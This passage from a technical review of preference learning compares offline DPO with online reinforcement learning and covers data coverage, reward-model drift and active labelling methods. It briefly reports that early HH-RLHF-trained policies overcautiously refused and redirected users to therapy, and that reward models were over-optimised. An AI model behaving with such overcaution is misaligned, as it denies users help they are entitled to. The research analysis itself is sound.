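3. The best policy for r̂ is proportional to exp( r̂ ), which is π̂ again.

Reinforcement learning therefore returns the policy that the offline method already found. With a reference policy, the implied reward is the one DPO uses, and the same steps again give π̂. For this case, Swamy and colleagues also assume that the policy class contains the best of all possible policies. Both results require exact optimisation, but they hold for any number of comparisons and any coverage.

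The result means that poor coverage harms both methods equally. In a variant of Song's three-response example, the reference policy produces y₁ and y₂ 49.5% of the time each and y₃ 1% of the time, and raters like y₁ and y₂ equally and never see y₃. With β = 1, DPO's loss is again the same for the reference policy as for a policy that produces y₃ 90% of the time. A reward model fits the votes equally well whether it scores y₃ the same as the others or 6.8 points higher, and the best policy for the second reward also produces y₃ 90% of the time. With either method, the votes don't determine which policy is right.

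The crucial assumption is that the two classes are the same. Suppose the reward model can't score any response more than 2 points above another, while DPO has no such limit. Reinforcement learning can then raise the share of y₃ to at most 6.9%, but DPO can raise it to 90%. Song and colleagues get a difference between the methods by limiting only the reward model in this way, whereas Swamy and colleagues assume that any such limit applies to both.

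In practice, the assumption holds only roughly. Developers often build both models from the same pretrained network, but the reward model has a different final layer and often a limited range of scores. Training can also favour different functions even when both networks could represent the same ones. Swamy and colleagues trained both kinds of reward from the same checkpoint on the same data, and the explicit reward model predicted held-out preferences better than the rewards implied by policies. This difference would not occur if the two classes were identical and optimisation were exact.

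Exact optimisation is also unrealistic. An optimal policy would assign higher probabilities to its better responses, but Tang and colleagues found that none of their policies, including those trained online, ranked their own responses reliably better than chance.

### What else could explain the online advantage

Swamy and colleagues then investigated why the equivalence fails. They trained Pythia models to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO both offline and online. For the online version, they sampled 25 responses to each prompt, ranked them with a learned reward model, and used the best and worst as a new pair. Although the reward model learned from the same human preferences as the offline policy, online training scored about 10 to 12 points higher, with GPT-4o as the judge. It also improved a policy already trained with offline DPO, and by more than a second pass over the offline data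 did.

They considered several explanations:

- **Fresh samples are valuable in themselves.** They reject this because the samples add no information about human preferences.
- **Offline methods fail to stay close to the reference policy.** They accept that this contributes, but not that it explains everything. Adding a KL penalty to DPO doesn't close the gap, and some methods without any reference policy perform well.
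- **Online training is an easier optimisation problem.** Their online and offline versions used the same optimiser, and almost tripling the online data by adding new prompts barely helped.
- **Reward models make better use of varied data.** They replaced the human dataset with responses from the starting policy, labelled by GPT-4o. Online training still improved a policy that had already been through offline DPO.
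- **Reward models generalise better to unfamiliar responses.** Their experiments agree with this, but the reward models were also better on familiar responses, so it leaves the underlying cause unexplained.

Adding prompts is one of the weaker tests, because it shows that online training gains little from more data but doesn't measure what it would lose without fresh responses. The test with GPT-4o's labels gives some support to the coverage explanation. One round of online training from the starting policy only roughly matched offline DPO when the offline responses came from that same policy, but it had a clear advantage when they came from the human dataset, which contains responses from many sources. This only hints that the source of the offline responses accounts for part of the usual gap, because the labels changed as well and GPT-4o was also the judge.

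Swamy and colleagues prefer the explanation that judging a response is often simpler than writing one. In their maze example, recognising a good route only requires checking that it reaches the exit without crossing a wall, while finding one requires knowing which way to turn at every junction. If networks learn simple functions from fewer examples, a reward model can learn the simple rule from limited data. Reinforcement learning then has to consider only policies that are best for some simple reward, whereas offline training searches the whole class of policies.

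They tested this on tasks where judging should be about as hard as writing. When the policy wrote two-word summaries, online training added at most about one percentage point to the win rate. It added nothing when the reward was ROUGE-L, which measures how many words a summary shares, in the same order, with one particular human summary. Judging by ROUGE-L requires knowing that human summary, and a model that knows it could copy it.

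Both results fit their explanation but also fit others. There are far fewer plausible two-word summaries than full-length ones, so a dataset of the same size covers them much better. ROUGE-L is hard to learn from comparisons, and a poor reward model would do little for online training under any explanation. Swamy and colleagues also found that the online advantage stayed about the same when they trained on smaller fractions of the data. A random subset has the same distribution of responses as the full dataset, so a coverage explanation also predicts this.

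Their explanation is largely compatible with one based on coverage. If training favours simple rewards, it in effect narrows the class of reward functions, so the same comparisons determine more of the reward. The explanation still depends on the simple reward being correct for the responses the policy ends up generating.

### Recent comparisons of response sources

Work from 2025 and 2026 shows that the policy's own responses are often, but not always, better training data than fixed responses. In *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization*, Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre (2025) trained policies on either the responses in a public dataset or new responses from the starting policy. An existing reward model, ArmoRM, scored both and stayed fixed, so the choice of responses could not affect what it had learned.

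Whether algorithms did better with the dataset's responses or the starting policy's own depended on the dataset. Magpie-Air contains responses from a stronger model than the ones Matrenok and colleagues trained, and most of the algorithms they compared did best on those responses. UltraFeedback's responses were generally worse than what the starting policies could write, and most algorithms did best on responses from the starting policy instead.

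The KL penalty also affected which responses worked better. On Magpie-Air, Matrenok and colleagues' new algorithm did better with the starting policy's own responses when β was 0.1, and better with the dataset's when β was 0.003. Coverage is a natural explanation. They describe their optimal policy as roughly equivalent to picking the best of 1/β + 1 samples, which is 11 for β = 0.1 and 334 for β = 0.003. If a developer draws six responses to a prompt, the chance that at least one matches the average rank of the best of 11 is about 41%. For the best of 334, it is about 2%. A few samples from the starting policy therefore represent the target for β = 0.1 fairly well but hardly represent the target for β = 0.003 at all, while a stronger model may regularly write responses that good.

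*CroCo* (2026) reports a clearer advantage for a model's own responses. In its main experiment, DPO on self-generated data came out ahead in 10 of 14 settings for EuroLLM-9B, a multilingual model. When the same procedure used responses from another model, aya-3B, the gains over the baseline were at most 1.7 points and often close to zero or negative. *CroCo* concludes that the source of the data matters, not its quality. But aya-3B is a smaller model, so its responses may differ in quality as well as in how familiar they are to EuroLLM-9B. The result shows that the source matters, but the experiment doesn't separate the effect of quality from that of familiarity.

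Many experiments also use "on-policy" data that are only approximately on-policy. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) uses the term for responses from the current policy or a recent checkpoint, and describes generating a batch before training and mixing it with older data as a less resource-intensive alternative to continuous sampling. Tang's finding that a little shuffling does no harm suggests that this can work if the policy doesn't change too much between batches.

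*Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) gives a theoretical reason for sampling repeatedly. It proves, for a simple class of policies, that each sufficiently large batch improves how well the policy's samples cover the target, which makes the next batch more informative. On-policy DPO then converges exponentially fast in the number of rounds, while any method limited to samples from the initial policy learns more slowly. This advantage requires new preferences in each round, so it can't explain why a policy also benefits when an old reward model scores its new responses.

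### The case for and against coverage

This dispute involves two kinds of coverage. The first is how well the human comparisons represent the responses that the final policy generates, which limits what the reward model can learn. The second is how well the responses used to train the policy represent what it generates now and what it should generate next. Most of these experiments keep the comparisons fixed and change only the training responses.

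Three results support a coverage explanation. HyPO's unlabelled samples helped by keeping the policy closer to the data. Tang's high-quality dataset, which contained nothing like the starting policy's responses, failed. In Matrenok's experiments, the best source of responses changed with the KL penalty. The most direct evidence about the coverage of the comparisons themselves is that Tang's preference model became less accurate as the policy moved away from them.

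Tang's shuffling test suggests that even a broad set of training responses can't replace on-policy sampling, at least for smaller policies and the loss tested. Tajwar's artificial task shows that fresh samples can help even when the reward is known exactly, so part of the online advantage doesn't come from gaps in the comparisons. Swamy's theorem shows that poor coverage alone can't make the two methods' results differ. The methods must also differ in the functions they can represent or in how well they optimise.

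The two-word summaries, the ROUGE-L test and *CroCo*'s change of generator can't isolate the effect of coverage, because each changes something else at the same time. A cleaner test would be to fit reward models to comparisons of different sets of responses, keeping the underlying preferences the same, and then train identical policies on-policy with each reward model. Tajwar's Min Length and Skew Length settings come closest to this, but their reward depends only on length.

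## What public datasets and developers' reports show

Developers change which responses people compare, usually because their models improve and they collect new data. A few have published what they did and how their reward models performed. To relate these reports to the theory, readers need to know the action-sampling distribution μ, which they must usually reconstruct from a description of the dataset.

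### How four datasets got their responses

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic collected HH-RLHF. *UltraFeedback* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) and *PKU-SafeRLHF* (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2024) describe the datasets in their titles. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) gives the rule SHP uses to turn Reddit scores into preferences.

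| Dataset | Who wrote the responses | Which responses form a pair | Size | What is known about the generators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Successive Anthropic models, mostly with 52 billion parameters | Two replies at the same turn of a live chat | About 162,000 comparisons | Counts for three stages of collection |
| UltraFeedback | A pool of 17 models | Replies from four models drawn at random for each prompt | 340,025 pairs | All 17 named, with equal chances |
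| SHP | Reddit users | Two comments on a post, if the later one has the higher score | 385,000 pairs | No generating model |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Three small Llama-based models | Replies selected to differ from each other | 166,800 pairs | Base models named, with each model's share |

UltraFeedback comes closest to having a known μ. Any two of its models are compared on about 4.4% of the 63,967 prompts, or some 2,800 times, so a comparison graph with models as nodes is fully connected. If a policy were identical to one of the 17 models, the ratio π/μ could not exceed 17, and its coverage coefficient would be at most about 4.1. But the pool of models dates from 2023, and the dataset never directly compares two replies from the same model, although a policy in training has to choose between its own possible replies. Cui and colleagues also gave each model a randomly chosen instruction, for example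 about honesty, so rerunning a model on the bare prompt would not reproduce its share of μ.

PKU-SafeRLHF has a different gap, in that it compares too few pairs of replies. For each prompt, Ji and colleagues sampled one reply at default settings and ten more at a higher temperature, then kept good replies that were dissimilar. This left about 265,000 replies to 44,600 prompts. Comparisons that link all the replies to the same prompt, across all prompts, would take at least 220,400 pairs, but the dataset has 166,800. So for many prompts, the comparisons alone cannot determine how all the replies rank.

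SHP's timing rule exists because an earlier comment has had longer to collect votes. As a side effect, the first comment on a post can never win a comparison and the last can never lose one. Fitting a separate score to each comment by maximum likelihood would therefore never give finite scores.

Anthropic collected HH-RLHF in three stages, and the responses being compared changed as its models did. The first stage used one model and produced 44,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 42,000 for "red-teaming", in which workers tried to provoke harmful replies. In the second stage, an early reward model usually picked the best of 16 samples to show workers. That stage added 52,000 helpfulness comparisons but only 2,000 for red-teaming. The third added 22,000 helpfulness comparisons from models that Anthropic updated roughly weekly for about five weeks. Anthropic often deployed several of these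 models at once, so the stage alone does not identify which model wrote a response.

Red-teamers also picked the more harmful of the two replies, and the chat continued from there. Beyond the first turn, the data contained few good answers to a harmful request. Early policies trained on these comparisons recommended therapy to users who expressed any displeasure. Their harmlessness scores were in the upper tail of the scores in the data, while their helpfulness scores were well inside the range. Bai and colleagues think that refusing is easy to learn and that the policies could not learn a better response from the dataset. They partly fixed the problem by using more helpfulness prompts in reinforcement learning, so missing comparisons were not the only cause.

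An outsider cannot calculate the coverage coefficient directly for any of the four datasets, because the calculation requires the probability of each response under μ. Anthropic's models are not public, three of the 17 models used for UltraFeedback are commercial, and the selection step in PKU-SafeRLHF changes the probabilities its models would give. Reddit comments are written by people, so no model's probabilities apply to them. Measuring coverage in features, as with Pukdee's connectivity, requires only the texts and an embedding model.

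A dataset's name does not fix its comparison distribution either, so two teams can both train reward models on "UltraFeedback" and use quite different comparisons. Meta's report *Llama 2* (2023) lists SHP with 74,882 comparisons, about a fifth of the full set, and *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence* uses four of SHP's 18 subreddits. *Data Checklist* (2024) describes a version of UltraFeedback with 64,000 pairs, one per prompt on average.

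### What happened when developers changed the data

Cui and colleagues trained one reward model on UltraFeedback alone and another on UltraFeedback plus three human-labelled datasets.

| Test set | UltraFeedback only | With human datasets added |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's helpfulness data | 66.7% | 71.0% |
| OpenAI's summaries | 66.8% | 74.0% |
| SHP | 68.4% | 73.7% |
| WebGPT (not in either training set) | 65.1% | 65.2% |

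Accuracy rose by four to seven points on the three sources that Cui and colleagues had added and barely changed on the fourth. This is consistent with the idea that comparisons mainly teach a reward model about responses like those compared. But the added data also shared prompts and raters' habits with the matching test sets, so the similarity of the responses may not explain all of the gain.

*Human or Synthetic?* (2026) compares three human datasets at fixed budgets. Models improved steadily with more data from HelpSteer3, in which annotators follow explicit guidelines. With SHP, performance levelled off or declined, and it fell below the untrained model's in every model family. Results for HH-RLHF were in between, although the test set was drawn from HH-RLHF's own distribution. According to the paper, the Reddit scores behind SHP's labels reflect humour and visibility as well as helpfulness,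 and models trained on SHP varied most in output length. SHP has both unfamiliar responses and noisy labels, so the experiment can't separate their effects. In Pukdee's test, by contrast, a reward fitted to SHP ranked UltraFeedback's pairs better than one fitted to HH-RLHF. The difference between ranking other models' responses and training a policy may be enough to explain the disagreement.

The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) published more of its choices than most developers. For *Tulu 3* (2024), it drew four replies to each prompt from a pool of models, had GPT-4o rate them, and paired the highest-rated reply with a random lower-rated one. It also made pairs in which one reply came from the model it was about to train. Among the pairs built on prompts reused from supervised training, 19,444 included a reply from that model and 96,911 came entirely from other models. The final mixes had 271,409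 pairs for the 8-billion-parameter model and 334,302 for the 70-billion-parameter model.

Two of Ai2's ablations are relevant to coverage. In the first, including the model's own replies improved the policy after DPO, compared with using only other models' replies to the same prompts, though the report shows the size of the gain only in a chart. In the second, Ai2 expanded UltraFeedback from 64,000 pairs to 383,000 by pairing the same four replies in more ways, and average performance stayed about the same. The extra pairs made the comparison graph denser without adding new responses, which seems to have helped DPO very little at this scale.

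Ai2's own mix also beat UltraFeedback, by 1.8 points for the smaller model and 3.3 for the larger. Ai2 suggests that UltraFeedback's replies come mostly from models weaker than Ai2's 70-billion-parameter model. That would be a coverage problem, but the new mix also had several times as many pairs, different prompts and newer labels, which could also explain the gain.

Ai2 later moved towards pairs with a deliberately large gap in quality. *Olmo 3* (2025) uses "delta learning", which is based on the idea that the difference in quality between the chosen and rejected replies matters more than the quality of either one. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) includes a typical case, in which Qwen3-32B writes every chosen reply and Qwen3-0.6B writes every rejected one.

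Both generators in that case have public weights, so anyone can use Pukdee's result on separate "good" and "bad" generators to calculate a reply's Bradley-Terry reward from its probability under each. The only judgement about quality in the pairs is the assumption that the larger model is better. The pairs may still train a useful policy, but they are a poor source for learning what people prefer.

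*Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) trained Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct with DPO on replies from five such pairs of generators, one pair at a time. The average gain over seven benchmarks was 0.55 points, compared with 3.18 points for the preference mix designed for Ai2's small OLMo 2 model, although nearly half of the mix's total gain came from a single instruction-following benchmark. A fixed pair of generators covers a narrower range of responses, but it also determines in advance which response is preferred, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of coverage.

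### Reward models that fall behind the policy

Anthropic and Meta both concluded early on that they had to keep collecting preference data. At Anthropic, Bai and colleagues retrained their reward models and policies about once a week and had workers compare responses from the new policies. Their final reward model was 74% accurate on held-out comparisons from the first stage of HH-RLHF, 70% on the second and 67% on the third. They took the decline as a sign that better responses are harder to tell apart.

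A reward model that matched the true preferences exactly could show the same decline. If every pair in a stage had the same reward gap, this model's accuracy would be 74% for a gap of 1.05 points and 67% for a gap of 0.71. Smaller gaps could therefore explain the whole drop, as could the smaller amount of data from the last stage or changes in the workforce, which Bai and colleagues say they did not hold fixed.

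Bai and colleagues have better evidence that unfamiliar responses were a problem. As training went on, workers' ratings of the policies stopped matching the reward model's predictions, and they attribute a significant part of the mismatch to distributional shift. In another test, the reward model scored a plausible but subtly wrong account of US presidential elections much higher than an honest "I don't know". Anthropic's researchers had written both answers, while the training data contained only text from models.

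Bai and colleagues also tried to measure over-optimisation by splitting their data in two, fitting a reward model to each half, and training a policy against one of the reward models. The two models gave the policy similar scores for roughly the first 150,000 training samples, and then their scores diverged. Both halves of the data came from the same generators, so any kind of response missing from one was probably missing from the other. Bai and colleagues acknowledge that the two models could therefore share an error that this test would not detect.

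Meta's researchers warned in *Llama 2* that "reward model accuracy can quickly degrade if not exposed to this new sample distribution". They cite earlier work for this claim and don't report an old reward model's accuracy on new responses. Meta gathered about 1.4 million comparisons in weekly batches, using its latest chat models to write responses before each new round of tuning. It also kept using some 1.5 million public comparisons, mostly between answers that people had written on online forums, and saw no harm from them.

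*CharacterFlywheel* (2026), a report on chat models in production, includes the measurement that *Llama 2* lacks. The developers tested each reward model on batches of data newer than any it was trained on. Accuracy was about 55–60% on static chats and 50–55% on interactive ones, compared with 50% for guessing. Adding a batch to the training data improved accuracy on that batch but hardly changed accuracy on earlier ones. The developers conclude that each batch captures fairly distinct preferences.

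This is the most direct record of ageing, but the cause is uncertain. Between batches, the conversation topics and the raters could have changed along with the models. Some of the low accuracy may not be due to ageing, since no reward model can exceed 55% on pairs that divide raters 55 to 45. The improvement after retraining shows that the old reward models had missed something they could have learned. A controlled test would hold the prompts and raters fixed, as Bai and colleagues partly did when they compared datasets of equal size.

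Many open recipes do not collect new comparisons. *Rufus-Air* (2026) trains its policy by reinforcement learning on the policy's own responses, but scores them all with an existing Skywork reward model and takes only prompts from HH-RLHF. *The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026) also starts from a Skywork reward model, built on Llama, and uses it to train two Qwen policies. The comparisons used to train these reward models can't include responses the new policies wrote during training.

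*Rufus-Air* reports that its developers scored several datasets before choosing prompts. HelpSteer3 looked promising because it had the largest average gap between chosen and rejected responses, but during training the reward model struggled to score responses to HelpSteer3's more complex instructions consistently. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) warns more generally that agreement with labels on a fixed dataset does not establish reliability on a policy's later responses.

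Developers of closed models publish little about which models write the responses they compare, how they pair those responses or what they discard. Even Meta, which published a detailed report, did not release its 1.4 million comparisons, so outsiders can't calculate their connectivity. They would need the model version and sampling settings for every response, including those that never reached a rater.

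### Sharing a base model with the policy

Meta initialised its reward models from its chat models so that each would have the same information as the policy. Its researchers argued that a reward model might otherwise favour invented facts that it lacked the information to identify as false. Anthropic saw a related problem when it trained much smaller policies on rewards learned from its 52-billion-parameter models' responses. Training became unstable, which Anthropic thought was probably because the small models' responses were unlike those in the data.

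Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, who built the RewardBench 2 benchmark, provide the best measurements. They trained the same policy, Tülu 3 8B SFT, with PPO on 17 different reward models. The policy's average over nine benchmarks was 54.1 before training. These seven runs used reward models with the same learning rate and one pass over the data:

| Reward model built on | Preference data | RewardBench 2 | Best of 16 | After PPO |
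|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B SFT | Skywork and Tülu | 67.9 | 53.8 | 60.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct (two runs) | Skywork and Tülu | 71.9–72.9 | 55.7–56.4 | 54.5–55.8 |
| Tülu 3 8B SFT (two runs) | Tülu | 59.1–60.0 | 53.0–53.6 | 59.5–60.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Tülu | 69.4 | 54.7 | 56.4 |
| Tülu 3 8B SFT | Skywork | 65.6 | 49.2 | 58.5 |

The reward models built on Llama did better on the benchmark and at picking the best of 16 responses, yet PPO gained three to six points less with them. Both starting points come from Llama 3.1 8B and differ only in later training. Changing the preference data to Skywork's alone reduced PPO's gain by less, about one to two points.

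Within each data mix, every reward model was trained on the same compared responses, so coverage in the data can't explain the difference between the starting points. One explanation is that the reward models give similar scores to the policy's initial responses but extrapolate differently once PPO moves the policy away from them. The best-of-16 results fit this explanation, because those responses all came from the policy before PPO training.

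The spread of the scores may also matter. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) finds that a more accurate reward model does not always train a better policy, even when accuracy is measured on the policy's own responses. If a reward model gives all of a policy's responses nearly the same score, the policy has little to learn from. In that paper, a learned reward worked better than the true reward early in training. Malik and colleagues repeated the Llama runs with a weaker KL penalty and the gap remained, so a simple mismatch between the penalty and the scale of the rewards is a less likely explanation.

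They did not run the reverse experiment, with a Llama Instruct policy and both kinds of reward model, so it is unclear whether PPO needs a matching reward model or the Llama-based ones were worse for PPO. They also left out reward models that use a different tokenizer from the policy, and therefore report no result for a Llama reward model training a Qwen policy, the combination in *The Flip Side of RLHF*.

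A reward model that shares the policy's base model may also score the policy's responses too highly. Malik and colleagues had reward models rank eight language models' responses to 977 prompts. Reward models built on each base family ranked that family's responses somewhat higher than other reward models did, whichever preference data they had been trained on. The PPO gains above, however, were measured on outside benchmarks, not by the reward model's own scores.

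The reward model with the best benchmark score may be built on a different base model from the developer's own. *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (2025) reports that replacing the usual Llama 3 base with the best alternative of similar size improved reward-model performance by 3% to 14%. That result concerns the reward model alone, not a policy trained on it. Malik and colleagues advise developers who use PPO to apply a high-scoring reward model's training recipe to their own base model, instead of downloading the finished reward model. This requires the original comparisons and does not fill any gaps in them.

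## Tests of remedies: choosing pairs, collecting again, reweighting and pessimism

A developer whose preference data cover the policy's responses poorly has four main options: choose more informative pairs to label, collect new comparisons from the updated policy, reweight the old comparisons, or make training avoid responses that the data cover poorly (pessimism). The first two add human labels. Reweighting and pessimism only change how training uses the existing labels, so they can't reveal a reward difference that those labels don't determine.

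### Choosing which pairs to label

Generating responses costs far less than having people compare them, so a team can generate many candidate pairs and label only the most useful ones. Optimal design, a branch of statistics, gives a rule for picking them. For linear rewards, the rule uses the error multiplier √( zᵀΣ⁻¹z ) defined earlier, which is largest where the labelled data give the worst coverage of a pair's feature difference z. A simple procedure repeatedly adds the candidate pair with the largest multiplier to the labelling list, updating the data covariance Σ after each addition.

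The standard formal version, as in *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism* (2025), picks the mix of pairs that minimises the largest value of zᵀΣ⁻¹z among the candidates. Statisticians call this a G-optimal design. A theorem published by Kiefer and Wolfowitz in 1960 shows that this minimised value equals the number of features, and that the same mix can be found by maximising the determinant of Σ, which is easier. *Optimal Design for Human Preference Elicitation* (2024) extends the theorem to lists of responses that raters rank. The calculation uses only the features, so a team can do it before anyone votes.

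In the earlier example, where only one pair in 10,000 had code in just one of its answers, the multiplier was 1 for an extra fact and 100 for code. A G-optimal design would make every pair differ in both, with the code and the extra fact in the same answer half the time. Both multipliers would then be 1 with the same number of labels.

This calculation treats all votes as equally informative, but they aren't. Feng, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2025), in *PILAF*, derive the information in a comparison for any sampling distribution. It depends on how differently the two responses' rewards change with the model's parameters, and on the variance of the vote, p(1 − p). An informative pair therefore has responses with very different features but similar quality. *Reviving The Classics* (2025) applies the same principle to the last layer of a neural reward model, and reports that comparing responses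 to different prompts made labelling significantly more efficient.

Nobody knows the quality gaps before voting starts, so these methods estimate them as votes come in. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) divides the uncertainty about a pair by the size of its reward difference, so votes go to pairs whose order is hard to settle. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026), which works with trajectories instead of text, picks the comparison expected to give the most information about the reward model's parameters. Suppose two reward functions fit the votes so far equally well. A vote on a new pair can't separate them if both give it even odds, but if one predicts a 90% chance that the first response wins and the other predicts 10%, a single vote gives about 0.53 bits of information about which is right.

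The choice of pairs depends on the assumed model of the reward. Suppose the candidate summaries run from 20 to 200 words and the developer assumes that the reward is linear in length. The pairs that differ most in length look most informative, so the design uses every vote to compare 20-word summaries with 200-word ones. If readers like 100-word summaries best, these votes will never show it. The review *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) cautions that optimal-design methods often rely on local approximations to the reward model.

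### PILAF and its label savings

Feng and colleagues change how the policy generates pairs instead of selecting from a fixed pool. Half the time, both responses come from the current policy π. Otherwise one comes from π⁺, which exaggerates the changes that training has made so far, and the other from π⁻, which partly undoes them:

π⁺ ∝ π · exp( r ) and π⁻ ∝ π · exp( −r ), where r = β · log( π/π₀ )

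Here r is the reward implied by DPO. In practice, each token is sampled using a weighted combination of the current and reference policies' raw scores. Suppose the reference policy gives two possible next tokens equal chances and the current policy picks the first 73% of the time. With β = 0.1, π⁺ picks it 75% of the time and π⁻ 71%. These small differences add up over a long response.

The reason for this scheme lies in the log-loss. For a pair with an estimated reward difference d, a small error changes the slope of the loss in proportion to σ(d)(1 − σ(d)), so errors on lopsided pairs count for less. The penalised reward that the policy should maximise has no such factor. In the theoretical version of PILAF, a pair appears with a frequency proportional to

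π(y₁) · π(y₂) / [ σ(d)(1 − σ(d)) ]

and the factor cancels. Pairs with an estimated gap of 2 points appear 2.4 times as often, relative to evenly matched pairs, as they would if both responses came from π. To a first approximation, each DPO step then moves the policy in the direction that raises its true penalised reward fastest. Feng and colleagues also prove that, for large datasets, the loss relative to the best policy shrinks in proportion to the number of parameters divided by the number of comparisons. This result assumes the Bradley-Terry model and a true reward that the model can represent.

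They tested PILAF on Llama-3.1-8B with prompts from HH-RLHF, and used a Skywork reward model in place of human raters. After a shared first round of training, the second round gave these results:

| Source of each pair | Reward | KL divergence | Penalised reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both from the current policy | −10.16 | 35.2 | −13.68 |
| Best and worst of eight, by implied reward | −10.13 | 32.4 | −13.37 |
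| One from the current policy, one from the reference | −10.51 | 22.9 | −12.80 |
| PILAF | −9.80 | 25.0 | −12.30 |

PILAF reached the other methods' final rewards about halfway through training. Feng and colleagues report "around 40% less training time" in their results, and savings of over 40% in annotation and computing costs in their introduction. But a team that labels a whole round of pairs before training on them saves labels only if it knows beforehand that it will need fewer. PILAF also takes about 1.5 times as much computation to generate a pair. Because the Skywork model both labelled the pairs and scored the final policies, the experiment doesn't show how many human labels PILAF would save.

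One test started from a policy that had overfitted a fixed off-policy dataset. When both responses in each pair came from that policy, its KL divergence rose quickly while its reward gains shrank. PILAF was unstable at first but ended with a higher reward and a much lower KL divergence. It still can't sample a kind of response that neither the current policy nor the reference policy ever generates.

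### Collecting again from the updated policy

In the first round, the current and reference policies are the same, so PILAF has no effect. Its benefits come from repeated collection, which Xiong, Dong and colleagues proposed earlier in *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023). They argue that offline PPO and DPO need data that cover the whole space of prompts and responses, which is almost impossible because the number of possible responses is exponentially large. Their method alternates between training the policy and collecting preferences on its new responses, from people or an external reward model. A second policy, the "enhancer", explores variants of the main one. The KL penalty always measures divergence from the original reference policy. Starting from Zephyr-SFT-7B, they trained a policy with a win rate of 34.79% on AlpacaEval 2.

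*Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* analyses a simpler procedure with no special exploration. In each round, the policy writes n pairs, raters label them, and DPO fits the next policy to them. The policy class is linear, with π proportional to π₀ · exp( θ · φ ). Let r_k be the distance between the parameters after k rounds and those of the best KL-penalised policy. Let C(r) be the worst coverage coefficient, in terms of features, of any policy within distance r of that target. Apart from a logarithmic factor, one round gives

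r²_(k+1) ≤ A · C(r_k) / n

where A doesn't depend on the round. C shrinks as the policy approaches the target, so a batch of the same size leaves a smaller error in the next round.

At the start, n must exceed a constant times C(R), where R bounds the initial distance. The distance then shrinks by a constant factor each round until it reaches a floor that depends on the batch size. If the first batch is smaller than required, the theorem doesn't guarantee that the second policy will be any closer than the first, so repeated collection still depends on the coverage of the starting policy.

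Suppose C(R) = 1,000, R = 3 and the target error is 0.1. If we ignore constants and logarithmic factors in the sample size, an offline method needs about 100,000 comparisons in the worst case, while on-policy DPO needs about 3,400 over three or four rounds. But the constants in the theorem are large. With ten features, plausible values for the other settings and a distance that halves each round, they give a batch size of over a million times C(R), so the theorem is useful for its rate but not for choosing a batch size.

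The analysis also suggests that large batches of labels are most valuable at the start, when coverage is bad, and at the end, when the team wants precision. Another option is to take half of each batch from the current policy and half from a fixed optimal design. This removes the dependence on initial coverage and needs only two rounds, whereas Xiong's algorithm, according to the paper, needs more rounds as the number of features grows. But the design has to be computed separately for every prompt over all possible responses, and the paper's language-model experiments don't include it.

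Those experiments compare on-policy DPO with DPO trained for the same number of passes on first-round responses. On Reddit summaries, the on-policy version improved over five rounds, while the offline version levelled off early and sometimes got worse. On general chat with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on-policy DPO raised the length-corrected win rate from 32.0% before training to 39.8%, 43.2% and 45.4% after successive rounds. Offline DPO reached 41.3% after three passes over the first batch. The on-policy version also received five times as many labelled pairs on summaries and three times as many on chat, so some of its advantage could come from having more labels, although the paper calls the summarisation baseline controlled. A reward model supplied all the labels, so neither experiment added human preferences.

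### When repeated rounds go too far

The same paper includes a test in which more rounds made the policy worse. REBEL, a method that fits the policy's implied reward differences to those of a reward model, restarts its KL penalty from the latest policy in every round. If each round reaches its optimum, the policy after K rounds is proportional to

π₀ · exp( K · r / β )

so repeating the procedure has the same effect as dividing β by K. In the earlier example with rewards of 0, 1 and 2 and β = 1, the top response's share would rise from 67% after one round to more than 99% after five. Any error in the reward would also count five times over.

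On general chat, REBEL's length-corrected win rate was 40.8%, 43.0%, 43.8%, 43.6% and 42.9% over five rounds. A modified version, which subtracts part of the reward that earlier rounds already built into the policy, rose from 39.0% to 44.1% and was still improving in the last round. This fits the explanation, but REBEL's decline is less than one point, and its penalty settings also changed over the first three rounds. The decline might instead come from chance, less varied responses, or errors in the reward model, which stayed the same throughout. Keeping the penalty tied to the original reference policy, as Xiong and colleagues do, avoids the compounding but doesn't correct a labeller's mistakes, which new labels from the same source will repeat.

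### Reweighting old comparisons

A developer who can't afford new labels can give more weight to existing comparisons whose responses most resemble the current policy's output. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) does this with importance weighting, a standard technique for estimating an average under one distribution using samples from another.

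If both responses in each pair are independent draws from μ, the probability of a record with prompt x, winner y⁺ and loser y⁻ is proportional to

P(x) · μ(y⁺ | x) · μ(y⁻ | x) · p(y⁺, y⁻)

where p is the probability that raters make that choice. If the policy π had written the responses, π would replace μ and nothing else would change. Dividing the new probability by the old one gives the weight

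w = [ π(y⁺ | x) · π(y⁻ | x) ] / [ μ(y⁺ | x) · μ(y⁻ | x) ]

The human preference probability cancels, so the developer doesn't need to know it. With enough data, minimising the weighted log-loss then gives the reward function that fits best on the policy's own responses.

Reweighting matters when no reward function in the class fits all the preferences. In the example with three groups of raters, the fitted reward ranks A first when the frequencies of A, B and C are (0.45, 0.45, 0.10), and B first when they are (0.25, 0.25, 0.50). To adapt the first dataset to a policy with the second set of frequencies, the developer multiplies each vote between A and B by 0.31 and each vote between C and either of them by 2.8, which moves B to first place. A policy trained on this reward writes C much less often, so another refit would rank A first again. The weights therefore have to change with the policy.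 If some reward function in the class did fit all the preferences, the weighted and unweighted fits would agree, given unlimited data, wherever the comparisons determine the reward, and weighting would mostly add noise.

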